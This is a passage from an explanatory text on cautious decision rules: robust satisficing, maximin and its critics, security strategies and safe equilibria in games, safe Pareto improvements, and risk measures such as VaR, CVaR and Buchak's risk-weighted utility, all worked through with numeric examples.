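An agent that needs 60 chooses A, one that needs 55 chooses C, and one that needs 52 chooses D. To use the rule, the agent has to specify how much it needs instead of how wrong its probabilities might be. This helps if the agent has a fixed obligation, such as a debt to repay, but otherwise the requirement may be as arbitrary as the size of a set of distributions.

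The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that the rule is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim presents it as an alternative to it. Suppose the agent chooses both an option and an error size h. For each possible error up to that size, the agent scores h if the option meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Maximising the worst score gives exactly Ben-Haim's choice.

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that this form of maximin is local, because it ranks plans only by the distance from the estimate to their nearest failure. Suppose a water company expects 500 mm of rain. One plan works between 400 and 600 mm and fails otherwise. Another works from 0 to 1,000 mm, except between 420 and 430 mm. The first tolerates an error of 100 mm and the second only 70 mm, so robust satisficing selects the first. That may be sensible if the forecast is good. But Ben-Haim recommends his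 method for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be very poor, and then the second plan looks much safer.

Ben-Haim replies that ordinary maximin requires the agent to specify a worst case, which the agent often can't do, while his rule sets no limit on the error in advance. He also says the two rules can lead to different choices. They can if the agent fixes the set of possibilities before applying maximin, but that doesn't answer the objection about poor estimates.

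### Harsanyi and Rawls

The best-known dispute about maximin is over how to choose the principles of a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing these principles without knowing what position they would occupy in the society. He argued that they would follow maximin and make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should treat every position as equally likely and maximise average utility.

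In a 1975 critique, Harsanyi described someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight that might crash. Maximin selects the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

The objection has less force against a rule that uses a set of distributions. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the dull job 0.8 and the good job 1. If only the flight carries a risk of death, the agent will fly to Chicago for the good job unless its set includes a crash probability of at least 20%, so it can be very unsure of the true risk and still go.

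Rawls had restricted maximin to choices with three features, which he took from the economist William Fellner. The agent must have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, it must care little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes it could hardly accept. The Chicago job has only the third feature, since air crashes are known to be rare and the traveller very much wants the better job. Rawls thought that the choice of a society had all three. His principles would guarantee basic liberties and a decent minimum, while others might permit serious losses of liberty.

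In 1974 Rawls added that his principle wasn't meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that a basic moral principle shouldn't depend on the number of people involved.

Rawls's conditions answer the flight example, but they also make maximin less distinctive. The second and third can be expressed as utilities. If the guaranteed outcome has a utility of 0.99, the best outcome 1 and the disaster 0, expected utility also selects the guarantee unless the probability of disaster is below 1%. Only the first condition gives the agent a reason to use a different rule, and it matters only if the agent can't tell whether the probability is below 1%.

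### Choosing the set

A rule that uses a set of distributions needs a criterion for which ones to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to rate each distribution by how reliable it is, given the agent's information, and discard those below a threshold. Suppose an agent may bet on three tennis matches. It knows that the players in the first are evenly matched and knows nothing about the players in the second. It knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which one. If the agent had to use a single probability, it would give each player a one-half chance of winning in all three matches. The threshold might leave only probabilities near one half for the first match, but allow probabilities near zero for the other two, so the agent would prefer to bet on the first.

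The agent still has to choose the threshold, and the boundary of the set will be partly arbitrary unless the agent can give an exact weight to every distribution, in which case it could average them and use ordinary expected utility. The threshold can change which option the agent chooses, because a distribution just inside the set may determine an option's score while one just outside has no effect. In the four-option example, an agent that allows an error of 5 percentage points chooses A, and one that allows 7 chooses C. The effect is greater when a disaster is possible. If A's outcome in state 3 were worth −10,000, allowing one more percentage point of error would lower A's score by about 101.

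Data can make the boundary less arbitrary. For example, an agent might choose a set large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability. Simeone describes a related technique, conformal prediction, which uses past cases to build a set of states that will include the true state with a chosen probability. The agent doesn't need to know the distribution that produced the cases. But the guarantee holds on average across cases, so the set may be less reliable for a particular kind of case. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, so it is little help with an unprecedented decision.

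### When no hypothesis describes the whole environment

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the learning agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This may be impossible if the environment contains the agent itself, or other agents at least as complex. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the theory of AI alignment, developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem.

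In this approach, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might specify what the agent will observe on even-numbered days and allow anything on odd-numbered days. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. The agent can therefore use the pattern it understands without inventing probabilities for everything else.

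The agent can also consider several such hypotheses and learn which ones fit. For suitable collections of hypotheses, if the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent eventually does about as well as that set allows it to guarantee. The guarantee may be weak if the set includes very bad environments, and it doesn't apply if the true environment is outside all the sets.

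## Guaranteeing a floor against other players

Another player, unlike nature, may have a motive to bring about the state that is worst for an agent. A player can guard against this by playing its maximin strategy, which guarantees its security level, v:

v = max over s of min over a of u(s, a).

Here s is one of the player's own strategies, pure or mixed, a is a combination of the other players' actions, and u(s, a) is the player's expected payoff. The rule is maxmin expected utility with a set of distributions that covers everything the others might do. To find its security level, a player needs to know its own payoffs but not the other players'.

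### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and player 2 then pays player 1 the amount shown.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom | 6 | 0 |

If player 1 plays Top with probability p, its expected payoff is 6 − 4p against Left and 4p against Right. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, so player 1 can guarantee an average of 3. Player 2 can play Left half the time, which makes both rows worth 3 and stops player 1 from averaging more. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

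John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. This amount is the game's value. Two maximin strategies therefore always form an equilibrium, and every equilibrium consists of two maximin strategies. In any equilibrium, player 1 gets at least the value, since otherwise player 1 would switch to a maximin strategy. Player 2 pays at most the value for the same reason, so the payment is exactly the value. Since player 1 can't gain by changing strategy, no row gives player 1 more than the value against player 2's strategy, so player 2's strategy is maximin. The same argument applies to player 1's strategy.

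This makes equilibrium strategies attractive in games such as chess and poker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) points out that a player who uses one and plays both positions can't lose on average against any opponent. But *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) notes that maximin and equilibrium strategies can differ if the game has more than two players or isn't zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy may then do very badly against someone who departs from the equilibrium.

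### Aumann's game

In 1985 the mathematician Robert Aumann discussed a game in which player 1 has the same payoffs as in the table above, but player 2 has different interests. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

Playing Top with probability 3/4 still guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3, but this strategy is no longer part of an equilibrium. Against it, player 2 gets 4.5 from Left and only 2.5 from Right, so player 2 would always play Left. Player 1 would then do better by playing Bottom.

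In the only equilibrium, both players choose their moves by tossing a fair coin. Player 1's expected payoff is 3, which equals its security level, but its equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that amount. If player 2 plays Right, player 1 gets 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2.

John Harsanyi had described a similar game in 1964. Player 1's maximin strategy guarantees 1.5, which is also its expected payoff in equilibrium, but its equilibrium strategy can yield as little as 0.4. Harsanyi called such games unprofitable and argued that rational players should choose maximin in them. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, quote Aumann's similar view that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". They also cite a 2002 experiment by John Morgan and Martin Sefton in which subjects sometimes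 favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium.

The case for the safe strategy isn't conclusive. If player 2 always plays Left, player 1 earns 4 with its equilibrium strategy and only 3 with its safe one. Player 2 has a reason to play Left if it expects player 1 to play safe. If player 1 foresaw this, it would play Bottom to earn 6, but if player 2 foresaw that too and played Right, player 1 would get 0. The safe strategy lets player 1 avoid this guessing, which matters more when it can't tell how far ahead player 2 is thinking.

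### How much of the equilibrium payoff a player can guarantee

In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) looks for other games in which a player can play safe without giving up any of their equilibrium payoff. He considers games with two players and two actions each, in which neither player has a dominated action and a player's two actions always give that player different payoffs against the same action by the other. He proves that if a player's safe strategy in such a game is mixed, it guarantees exactly what the player gets in one of the equilibria.

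The reason is that player 2 makes player 1 indifferent between its rows in a mixed equilibrium. An opponent that only wanted to harm player 1 would do the same, since any other mix would make one row more profitable. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore the same against both opponents. If its payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, that payoff is

(ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

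In Aumann's game this is (0 − 24) / (2 + 0 − 4 − 6) = 3.

But a game may have better equilibria than the mixed one. Suppose two users must each send a message down one of two lines. The fast line is worth 90 to a user who has it alone, the slow line is worth 72, and two users on the same line each get half its value. A user who picks the fast line with probability 4/9 guarantees itself an expected 60. In the mixed equilibrium, each user picks the fast line with probability 2/3 and also expects 60. In the game's two other equilibria, the users take different lines, so one gets 90 and the other gets 72. Each user therefore gets at least 12 more than the 60 it could guarantee itself.

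The equality can fail if the safe strategy isn't mixed. Tennenholtz gives this counterexample:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Player 1's safe strategy is to play Bottom every time, which guarantees 50. In the only equilibrium, player 2 plays Left a fifth of the time and player 1 expects 52, but a purely hostile player 2 would never play Left. Playing safe loses little here, whereas player 1's equilibrium strategy, tossing a fair coin, would average only 45 if player 2 always played Right.

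Tennenholtz also studies many users sharing the two lines. The fast line is worth X in total and the slow line αX, where α is between 0.5 and 1. The users on each line share its value equally. If there are n users, each gets about (1 + α)X/n in equilibrium, because they spread out until a user gets about the same value on either line.

A cautious user can instead pick the fast line with probability α/(1 + α). If a fraction β of the others use the slow line, and n is large, its expected payoff is approximately

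[αX / ((1 + α)n)] × 1 / (β(1 − β)).

The user's payoff is lowest when the others split evenly between the lines, but it is still 4α/(1 + α)² of the user's equilibrium payoff. That fraction is 8/9 when α = 0.5 and about 99% when α = 0.8. The guarantee is high because the others can't crowd one line without leaving the other less crowded.

Whatever the slow line's speed, a user can still guarantee at least three quarters of the equilibrium payoff by always taking the fast line when α is below 1/3.

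The guarantee is much lower in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Tennenholtz assumes that each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that no one bids more than their valuation. With two bidders, the equilibrium strategy is to bid half of one's valuation. Someone who values the item at 0.8 bids 0.4 and expects a profit of 0.32. If the rival bids their full valuation, the expected profit falls to 0.16. With many bidders, the guaranteed share of the equilibrium payoff falls to 1/e, or about 37%. Even this guarantee depends on knowing how the valuations are distributed, so the bidder still needs probabilities.

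### When both players play safe

A security level is a minimum, and a player that protects it may receive more. Hargreaves Heap and Seven therefore compare what players actually get when both use maximin with what they get in equilibrium. In one of their games, player 1 has two actions and player 2 has three:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

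Player 1's safe strategy is to play Top with probability 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. Player 2's is to play Left, which guarantees 1. When both play safe, each expects 7/3. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays each of its two actions with probability 1/2, and player 2 plays Left and Right with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 then expects 3/2 and player 2 expects 2, so both do worse than when both play safe.

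Each player's caution happens to help the other in this game. Player 1 plays Bottom more often than in equilibrium, which helps player 2, and player 2 never plays Right, which helps player 1. But neither is playing a best response. Player 2 could raise its payoff to 8/3 by switching to Right, which would reduce player 1's to 2/3.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that mutual maximin can't be better for both players than every equilibrium if each has only two actions. It can be if one player has at least three actions and the other at least two, and small changes to the payoffs don't usually reverse that ranking. The opposite ranking is just as robust and can occur when each player has only two actions.

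To find out how common each result is, they examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions per player and a strict ranking of the nine outcomes, allowing only unmixed strategies. One third of these games have exactly one equilibrium. In 73% of that third, mutual maximin gives the same outcome as the equilibrium. It is better for both players in 4% and worse for both in 23%. So when the two outcomes differ in these games, the equilibrium is better about six times as often as mutual maximin.

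Mutual caution has a clearer advantage in a model of conflict. Two players each have resources worth 100, which they divide between weapons and production. They then share the total output in proportion to their weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on weapons and receives 50. A maximin player prepares for an opponent that spends everything on weapons. The player's own production would then be the only output to share, and spending more on weapons would reduce it. The player therefore spends only 41.4 on weapons, and two such players receive 58.6 each.

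The result can also depend on how much is at stake. Suppose two players can each pay for a safeguard, and either safeguard would protect them both. A player pays 50x² for a safeguard that works with probability x. In equilibrium, each player relies partly on the other and spends too little. A maximin player assumes it will get no help and spends more. If protection is worth 50 to each player, two maximin players expect 25 each, compared with 22.2 in equilibrium. If it is worth 90, they spend too much on overlapping protection and expect 48.6 each, compared with 53.9 in equilibrium.

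Outsiders, such as a firm's customers, may also bear some of the cost of playing safe. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that when two competing firms with moderate capacity limits both play safe, they produce less, so the price rises and both earn more.

The case for maximin can be stronger when a game has several equilibria, because players may fail to coordinate on one. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a game with two equilibria, one paying the players 4 and 2 and the other paying them 3 and 5. If they aim for different equilibria, both get nothing. If each picks an equilibrium at random, each averages 1.75, less than the 2 either could have guaranteed by playing safe. If both play safe, they get 3 and 12.

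The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that a firm which doesn't act as if it were maximising profit won't survive competition, which suggests that players who use other rules will die out. But in one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games, maximin players do better on average than equilibrium players if everyone is equally likely to meet each type. Two maximin players get 6.125 each, and two equilibrium players get 5.75 each. When the two types meet, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player gets 5.625.

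The comparison leaves out other types of player. One of the three actions in this game earns 7.625 against a maximin player, so players who always chose that action could spread through a population of maximin players. The maximin players would get 6.5 when they met one, so they wouldn't suffer.

### Allowing for an irrational opponent

Ganzfried proposes safe equilibrium, a compromise between maximin and equilibrium. The player assumes that, with probability ε, its opponent will do whatever harms the player most, and will otherwise make the best response to the player's strategy. In a safe equilibrium, the player's strategy is the best response to this combination. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when ε is 0 and a maximin strategy when ε is 1. An opponent may seem irrational because the player has misjudged how it values the outcomes, or because it is following another equilibrium.

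He illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, they each get 0. If neither does, they crash and each get −10. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and gets −0.1 on average.

A hostile opponent always drives straight on. Player 1 is indifferent between its two actions when the opponent's total chance of going straight is 10%. If ε is 4%, the rational part of the opponent's behaviour can make up the other 6 percentage points, so player 1 can keep its equilibrium mix. If ε is above 10%, going straight is too dangerous, so player 1 always swerves. A rational opponent then always goes straight, and player 1's expected payoff drops to −1.

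When ε is below 10%, player 1 always goes straight in one safe equilibrium and always swerves in another, so ε alone doesn't determine what player 1 should do. Safe equilibrium therefore doesn't solve the problem of multiple equilibria, and it also requires the player to choose a probability for hostile behaviour.

In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The lowest expected payoffs in this table follow from the payoffs he gives.

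| Probability of a hostile attacker (ε) | Chance of guarding each target | Defender's lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31% | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 31% to 57% | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 57% | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The first row is the defender's equilibrium strategy and the last is its maximin strategy. Maximin guarantees −0.96, the same as the defender's expected payoff in equilibrium, so the defender has no reason to compromise between the two in this game. A compromise is more useful in a game like Chicken, where the guarantee of −1 is much lower than the payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

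Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists. In general, finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and no one knows a fast method for that. His exact algorithm took under a second on average for random two-player games with 20 actions per player. For three-player games with five actions per player, it averaged almost eight minutes.

### Exploiting weak opponents safely

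Equilibrium play in a zero-sum game protects against strong opponents but may win little from weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a round, choosing each action at random with equal probability averages 0 points against every opponent, including one that always plays rock. A player that switches to paper wins more from that opponent but loses if the opponent starts playing scissors.

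Ganzfried describes methods for repeated zero-sum games that let a player take some risk without giving up its overall guarantee. The amount at risk changes during play. One method is to risk only what the opponent has already given away by mistake. Suppose a player who runs out of time loses the round. If the opponent runs out of time once, a player that was choosing each move with equal probability is one point ahead of its guarantee. It can then try to exploit the opponent, as long as its worst expected loss is at most one point.

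If the player staked points that it won by luck, its guaranteed average would fall below zero, because it would risk its lucky wins but have no way to recover its unlucky losses. It also can't gain spare points by choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability against an opponent that always plays rock on time, so it can exploit that opponent only by accepting a lower guarantee.

In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling developed a method for making this trade, called the restricted Nash response, and tested it in poker. The player first builds a model of its opponent, perhaps from past games. It assumes that the opponent will follow the model with probability p and otherwise play a best response to the player's own strategy. The player's best response to this restricted opponent wins as much as possible against the model without letting the guarantee fall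 below some level.

For example, suppose a model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time and paper and scissors each a quarter of the time. The method gives three strategies as p increases.

| Confidence in the model (p) | Rock, paper, scissors | Average against the model | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
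| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain while taking one third of the maximum risk. Ganzfried reports a similar pattern from the original research, where for some values of p the player became much less exploitable while winning only slightly less from the modelled opponent. He suggests extending the method to other games by replacing the hostile part of a safe equilibrium with a model of each opponent.

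### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a guarantee based on changing the game. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and no one worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been, no matter how the original game would have turned out.

Games are usually hard to compare in this way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which has several equilibria.

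Some changes avoid the problem. Suppose two companies in a dispute each send a representative, who can stand firm or yield. The payoffs are the same as in Chicken, with a lawsuit that costs each company 10 if both representatives stand firm. The companies agree to replace the lawsuit with arbitration, which costs them 2 each.

This agreement could make both companies worse off. In the new mixed equilibrium, the representatives stand firm half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and each company's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5. To avoid this, the companies can reward their representatives as though the companies would still lose 10 in a clash. The representatives then have the same incentives as before, and if they behave as they did before, the only change is that each company loses 2 instead of 10 when both stand firm. The companies don't need to know how likely a clash is.

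*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to players who act through computer programs. Each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs switch to an outcome better for both players.

The guarantee still depends on an assumption about behaviour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that play in one game will match play in another if the two have the same structure and neither contains an action that is always worse than some alternative. In the example, the representatives must therefore ignore the arbitration agreement when they decide whether to stand firm.

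A company also has a reason to cheat. If it secretly told its representative that a clash would cost only 2, and the other representative still stood firm a tenth of the time, its representative would always stand firm. The cheating company would average 0.7 and the other −1.1. Each company therefore needs a way to check what the other has told its representative.

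## Averaging the worst outcomes

Guaranteeing an outcome in every case can mean giving up a lot, and many agents would settle for a guarantee that holds in most cases. Value at risk (VaR) provides this, since an option reaches its VaR with probability at least 1 − α. Banks adopted VaR in the 1990s because it summarises the risk of a large portfolio in one number.

### How VaR can penalise diversification

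Suppose two bonds default independently, each with a probability of 4%. An investor who holds one of them gets −100 if it defaults and 0 otherwise. When α is 5%, each bond has a VaR of 0, because its chance of default is below 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. This is above 5%, so the VaR of holding both is −100.

If the investor bought two units of the same bond instead, the payoff would be −200 with probability 4%, and the VaR would still be 0. A rule that maximises VaR therefore favours putting everything into one bond, although this makes a loss of 200 twenty-five times as likely.

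CVaR ranks the two portfolios the other way. With two units of one bond, the worst 5% of cases are 4% at −200 and 1% at 0, an average of −160. With one unit of each bond, they are 0.16% at −200 and 4.84% at −100, an average of −103.2.

### Coherent measures of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. For a score where higher is better, they are:

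- Monotonicity: if one position pays at least as much as another in every state, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed sum to the payoff in every state adds the same sum to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Superadditivity: two positions held together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

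Translation invariance lets a regulator read the score as an amount of capital. A portfolio with a score of −103.2 needs 103.2 in cash to bring its score to zero. Superadditivity stops a bank from reducing this requirement by splitting itself up. Under VaR, a bank that held both bonds would need capital of 100, while two subsidiaries with one bond each would need none. VaR does have the other three properties, and expected payoff, worst payoff and CVaR have all four.

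Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four. A holding ten times as large may be more than ten times as risky, because selling it quickly would push down the price. Later theorists therefore studied a wider class, the convex risk measures, which still reward diversification but don't have to grow in proportion to the holding.

A coherent score is always the lowest expected payoff over some set of probability distributions, a result that Ang, Sun and Yao call classical in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with payoffs in place of utilities, as *Risk measures and robust optimization problems* points out. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set describes what the agent doesn't know, but an agent with a coherent measure may know the probabilities exactly and use the other distributions only to express caution.

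### Calculating CVaR

Sorting an option's payoffs to find the worst cases is awkward when the agent is also adjusting the option, such as a portfolio with hundreds of holdings, because every adjustment can change which cases are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that avoids the sorting. For an option with payoff X, it uses the formula

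CVaR = max over t of { t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / α },

where E stands for the average over all cases. The agent tries out a payoff level t, credits the option with t, and deducts 1/α for each unit by which the option falls below t on average. For option C, which pays 60 with a probability of 90% and 50 otherwise, the results at α = 20% are:

| Level t | Average amount by which C falls below t | Score |
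|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| 60 | 1 | **55** |
| 65 | 6 | 35 |

The highest score, 55, is C's CVaR, and the level of t that produces it, 60, is its VaR. Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the score and deducts the probability of a payoff below t, divided by α. Between 50 and 60 that probability is 10%, so each unit deducts 0.5. Above 60 it is 100%, so each unit deducts 5. In general, the score rises with t until the probability of a payoff below t reaches α, and that point is the VaR.

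With a finite list of scenarios, maximising this formula over portfolios is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. VaR is much harder to maximise because it can have many local peaks. A high CVaR also guarantees a VaR at least as high, since the average of the worst cases can't be higher than the best of them.

Some textbooks define CVaR as the average of all payoffs at or below the VaR. This works for continuous distributions but fails for C. Because C never pays more than its VaR of 60, the average covers every case and comes to 59 instead of 55. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to distributions of this kind, which are common in finance because analysts often work with a list of scenarios or a finite sample.

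CVaR is also the average of an option's VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use this fact to choose among chains of AI agents. In one of their examples, each agent flies a drone from one room to the next, and the result of a chain depends on how close the drone ever comes to an obstacle. The number of possible chains can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so their algorithm builds a good chain step by step and divides α among the agents. If one agent has at most a 2% chance of coming within a metre of an obstacle, and the next has at most a 3% chance, the chain has at most a 5% chance. The algorithm uses this to estimate the chain's VaR, then averages the estimates for different levels to estimate its CVaR. In simulated control tasks, both estimates were close to the true values.

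### Between expected utility and maximin

The set of distributions that corresponds to CVaR is easy to describe. It contains every distribution that multiplies no state's original probability by more than 1/α. CVaR is the lowest expected payoff over this set:

CVaR = min over Q of Σ Q(s) × X(s), with Q(s) ≤ P(s)/α for every state s,

where P is the original distribution and Q is a distribution in the set.

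When α is 20%, a state can become at most five times as likely, so the probability of state 3 in the four-option example can rise from 10% to 50%. For C, the worst distribution assigns 50% to state 3 and 50% to states where C's payoff is 60, so the expected payoff is 55, as before. For A, the worst distribution assigns 50% to state 3 and 50% to state 2, so the expected payoff is 30.

| α | Largest multiple | A | B | C | D |
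|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | **52** |
| 20% | 5 | 30 | 31 | **55** | 52 |
| 50% | 2 | 36 | 49.6 | **58** | 52 |
| 100% | 1 | **65** | 55.8 | 59 | 52 |

When α is 100%, no state can become more likely than it was, so only the original distribution remains and CVaR equals the expected payoff. When α is 10% or less, any of the three states can have a probability of 1, so CVaR equals the worst payoff. The agent therefore moves from expected utility to maximin as α falls. It chooses A if α is above 91%, C if α is between 12.5% and 91%, and D if α is below 12.5%.

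Unlike CVaR, maximin chooses D however unlikely state 3 is. If that state had one chance in a million, CVaR at 20% would raise the chance to at most five in a million and choose B, with a score just below 62. CVaR therefore avoids Harsanyi's complaint that a maximin agent could never cross a street. But it doesn't protect against a state that the agent has wrongly given a probability of zero, because five times zero is still zero.

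### Prediction sets for cautious decisions

Maximising VaR also amounts to applying maximin to a well-chosen set of states with a total probability of at least 1 − α. Simeone proves this by first noting that if an option pays at least v in every state of such a set, it pays at least v with a probability of at least 1 − α, so its VaR is at least v. Conversely, the states in which an option pays at least its VaR have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so they form a set that guarantees the VaR. The agent can therefore maximise VaR by choosing the option and the set together.

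Any set of states with enough probability gives a valid guarantee, but the guarantee may be low. In the four-option example with α at 20%, the set of all three states guarantees only 52, while the best set, which omits state 3, guarantees 62 with option B. B looks cautious, but the best set omits state 3 because B yields nothing there.

The result is useful when one party makes the prediction and another makes the decision. A doctor might receive a list of possible diagnoses from a computer model instead of a probability for each one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) compares such lists, called prediction sets, with calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. An agent that wants the highest expected utility and knows only the forecast can't do better than act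 as if the forecast were true. The paper shows that prediction sets can serve an agent that wants the highest VaR equally well.

Kiyani and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of cases. In each case, the agent chooses an action and names a utility level that the action should reach. The chosen actions must reach their named levels in at least 1 − α of all cases, and the agent wants the average of these levels to be as high as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the agent can achieve the highest possible average by applying maximin to the right prediction sets. They also consider an agent that receives its sets from someone else and knows only that the sets contain the truth in at least 1 − α of cases. Maximin then gives the best guarantee across all the distributions that fit this fact.

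Because the condition applies to the cases as a whole, the agent can take more risk in some than in others. Suppose half of a hospital's patients can have either a treatment that is worth 100 with 92% probability and nothing otherwise, or a safe alternative worth 40. The other half have certain outcomes. If each patient must have at least a 95% chance of reaching the promised level, the hospital gives the first group the safe alternative. If the 95% applies to all patients together, it can promise the first group 100, because an 8% failure rate in half the patients is 4% overall. The average promise rises, but each patient in the first group faces an 8% risk of failure, which is more than the 5% allowed overall.

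Conformal prediction can produce sets with this overall guarantee from past data. Suppose the hospital has records of 99 patients with known diagnoses. It uses a model to rate how surprising each true diagnosis was, given the patient's symptoms, and finds the 95th lowest rating. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis rated no higher than that. If the new patient comes from the same population, their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list will contain it at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though the lists will then be long.

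A single cut-off for surprise doesn't reflect how much each diagnosis matters to the choice of treatment. Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that also uses the utilities to build the sets, and they prove that it keeps the guarantee with a finite amount of data. In tests on medical diagnosis and product recommendations, it achieved higher utility than earlier conformal methods at every level of risk they tried, and it also did better than an agent that simply trusted the model's best guess.

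Unlike a patient's diagnosis, which doesn't depend on the treatment chosen, a customer's spending may depend on which email a shop sends. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the method to such cases by giving each action its own prediction set. Zheng and Jin point out that it isn't enough for each set to be right 95% of the time. Suppose the sets for two emails are each wrong in 5% of cases, never in the same case, and always because they are too optimistic. An agent that always prefers the email with the more optimistic set will rely on a wrong set 10% of the time, for the same reason that the optimizer's curse arises.

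Zheng and Jin instead require the set for the chosen action to be right with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that the best sets of this kind let the agent do as well as it could by optimising its decisions directly. In simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, the guarantee held and their method gave higher utility than existing ones.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

CVaR gives equal weight to the cases in the tail and no weight to the rest. Buchak's theory lets the weight fall more gradually. Suppose an option's possible outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁ to uₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

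u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The agent starts from the worst outcome, which it is sure to reach, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The function r, which expresses the agent's attitude to risk, rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p in between, the agent discounts improvements that it might not get.

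Buchak often uses r(p) = p² as an example. C guarantees 50 and has a 90% chance of 60, so its score is 50 + 0.81 × 10 = 58.1. The scores for A, B and D are 44.3, 50.2 and 52. With this function, an option's score is the average result of drawing two outcomes from it independently and keeping the lower one.

The same function can explain the Allais choices. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The sure million scores 1, and the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.98 + 0.01, or about 0.99. In the other pair, a 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02, and an 11% chance of $1 million scores about 0.012. The agent therefore prefers the sure million in one pair and the chance of $5 million in the other, as most people do.

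To get CVaR from the formula, we set r(p) to zero for every p up to 1 − α and let it rise in a straight line to 1 after that. When α is 20%, r(0.9) is 0.5, so C scores 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. A's improvement from 40 to 130 has a probability of only 30%, so it gets no weight, and A scores 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. If every improvement has to count for something, r must rise everywhere. CVaR is then the limit as the weight on improvements outside the tail shrinks to zero.

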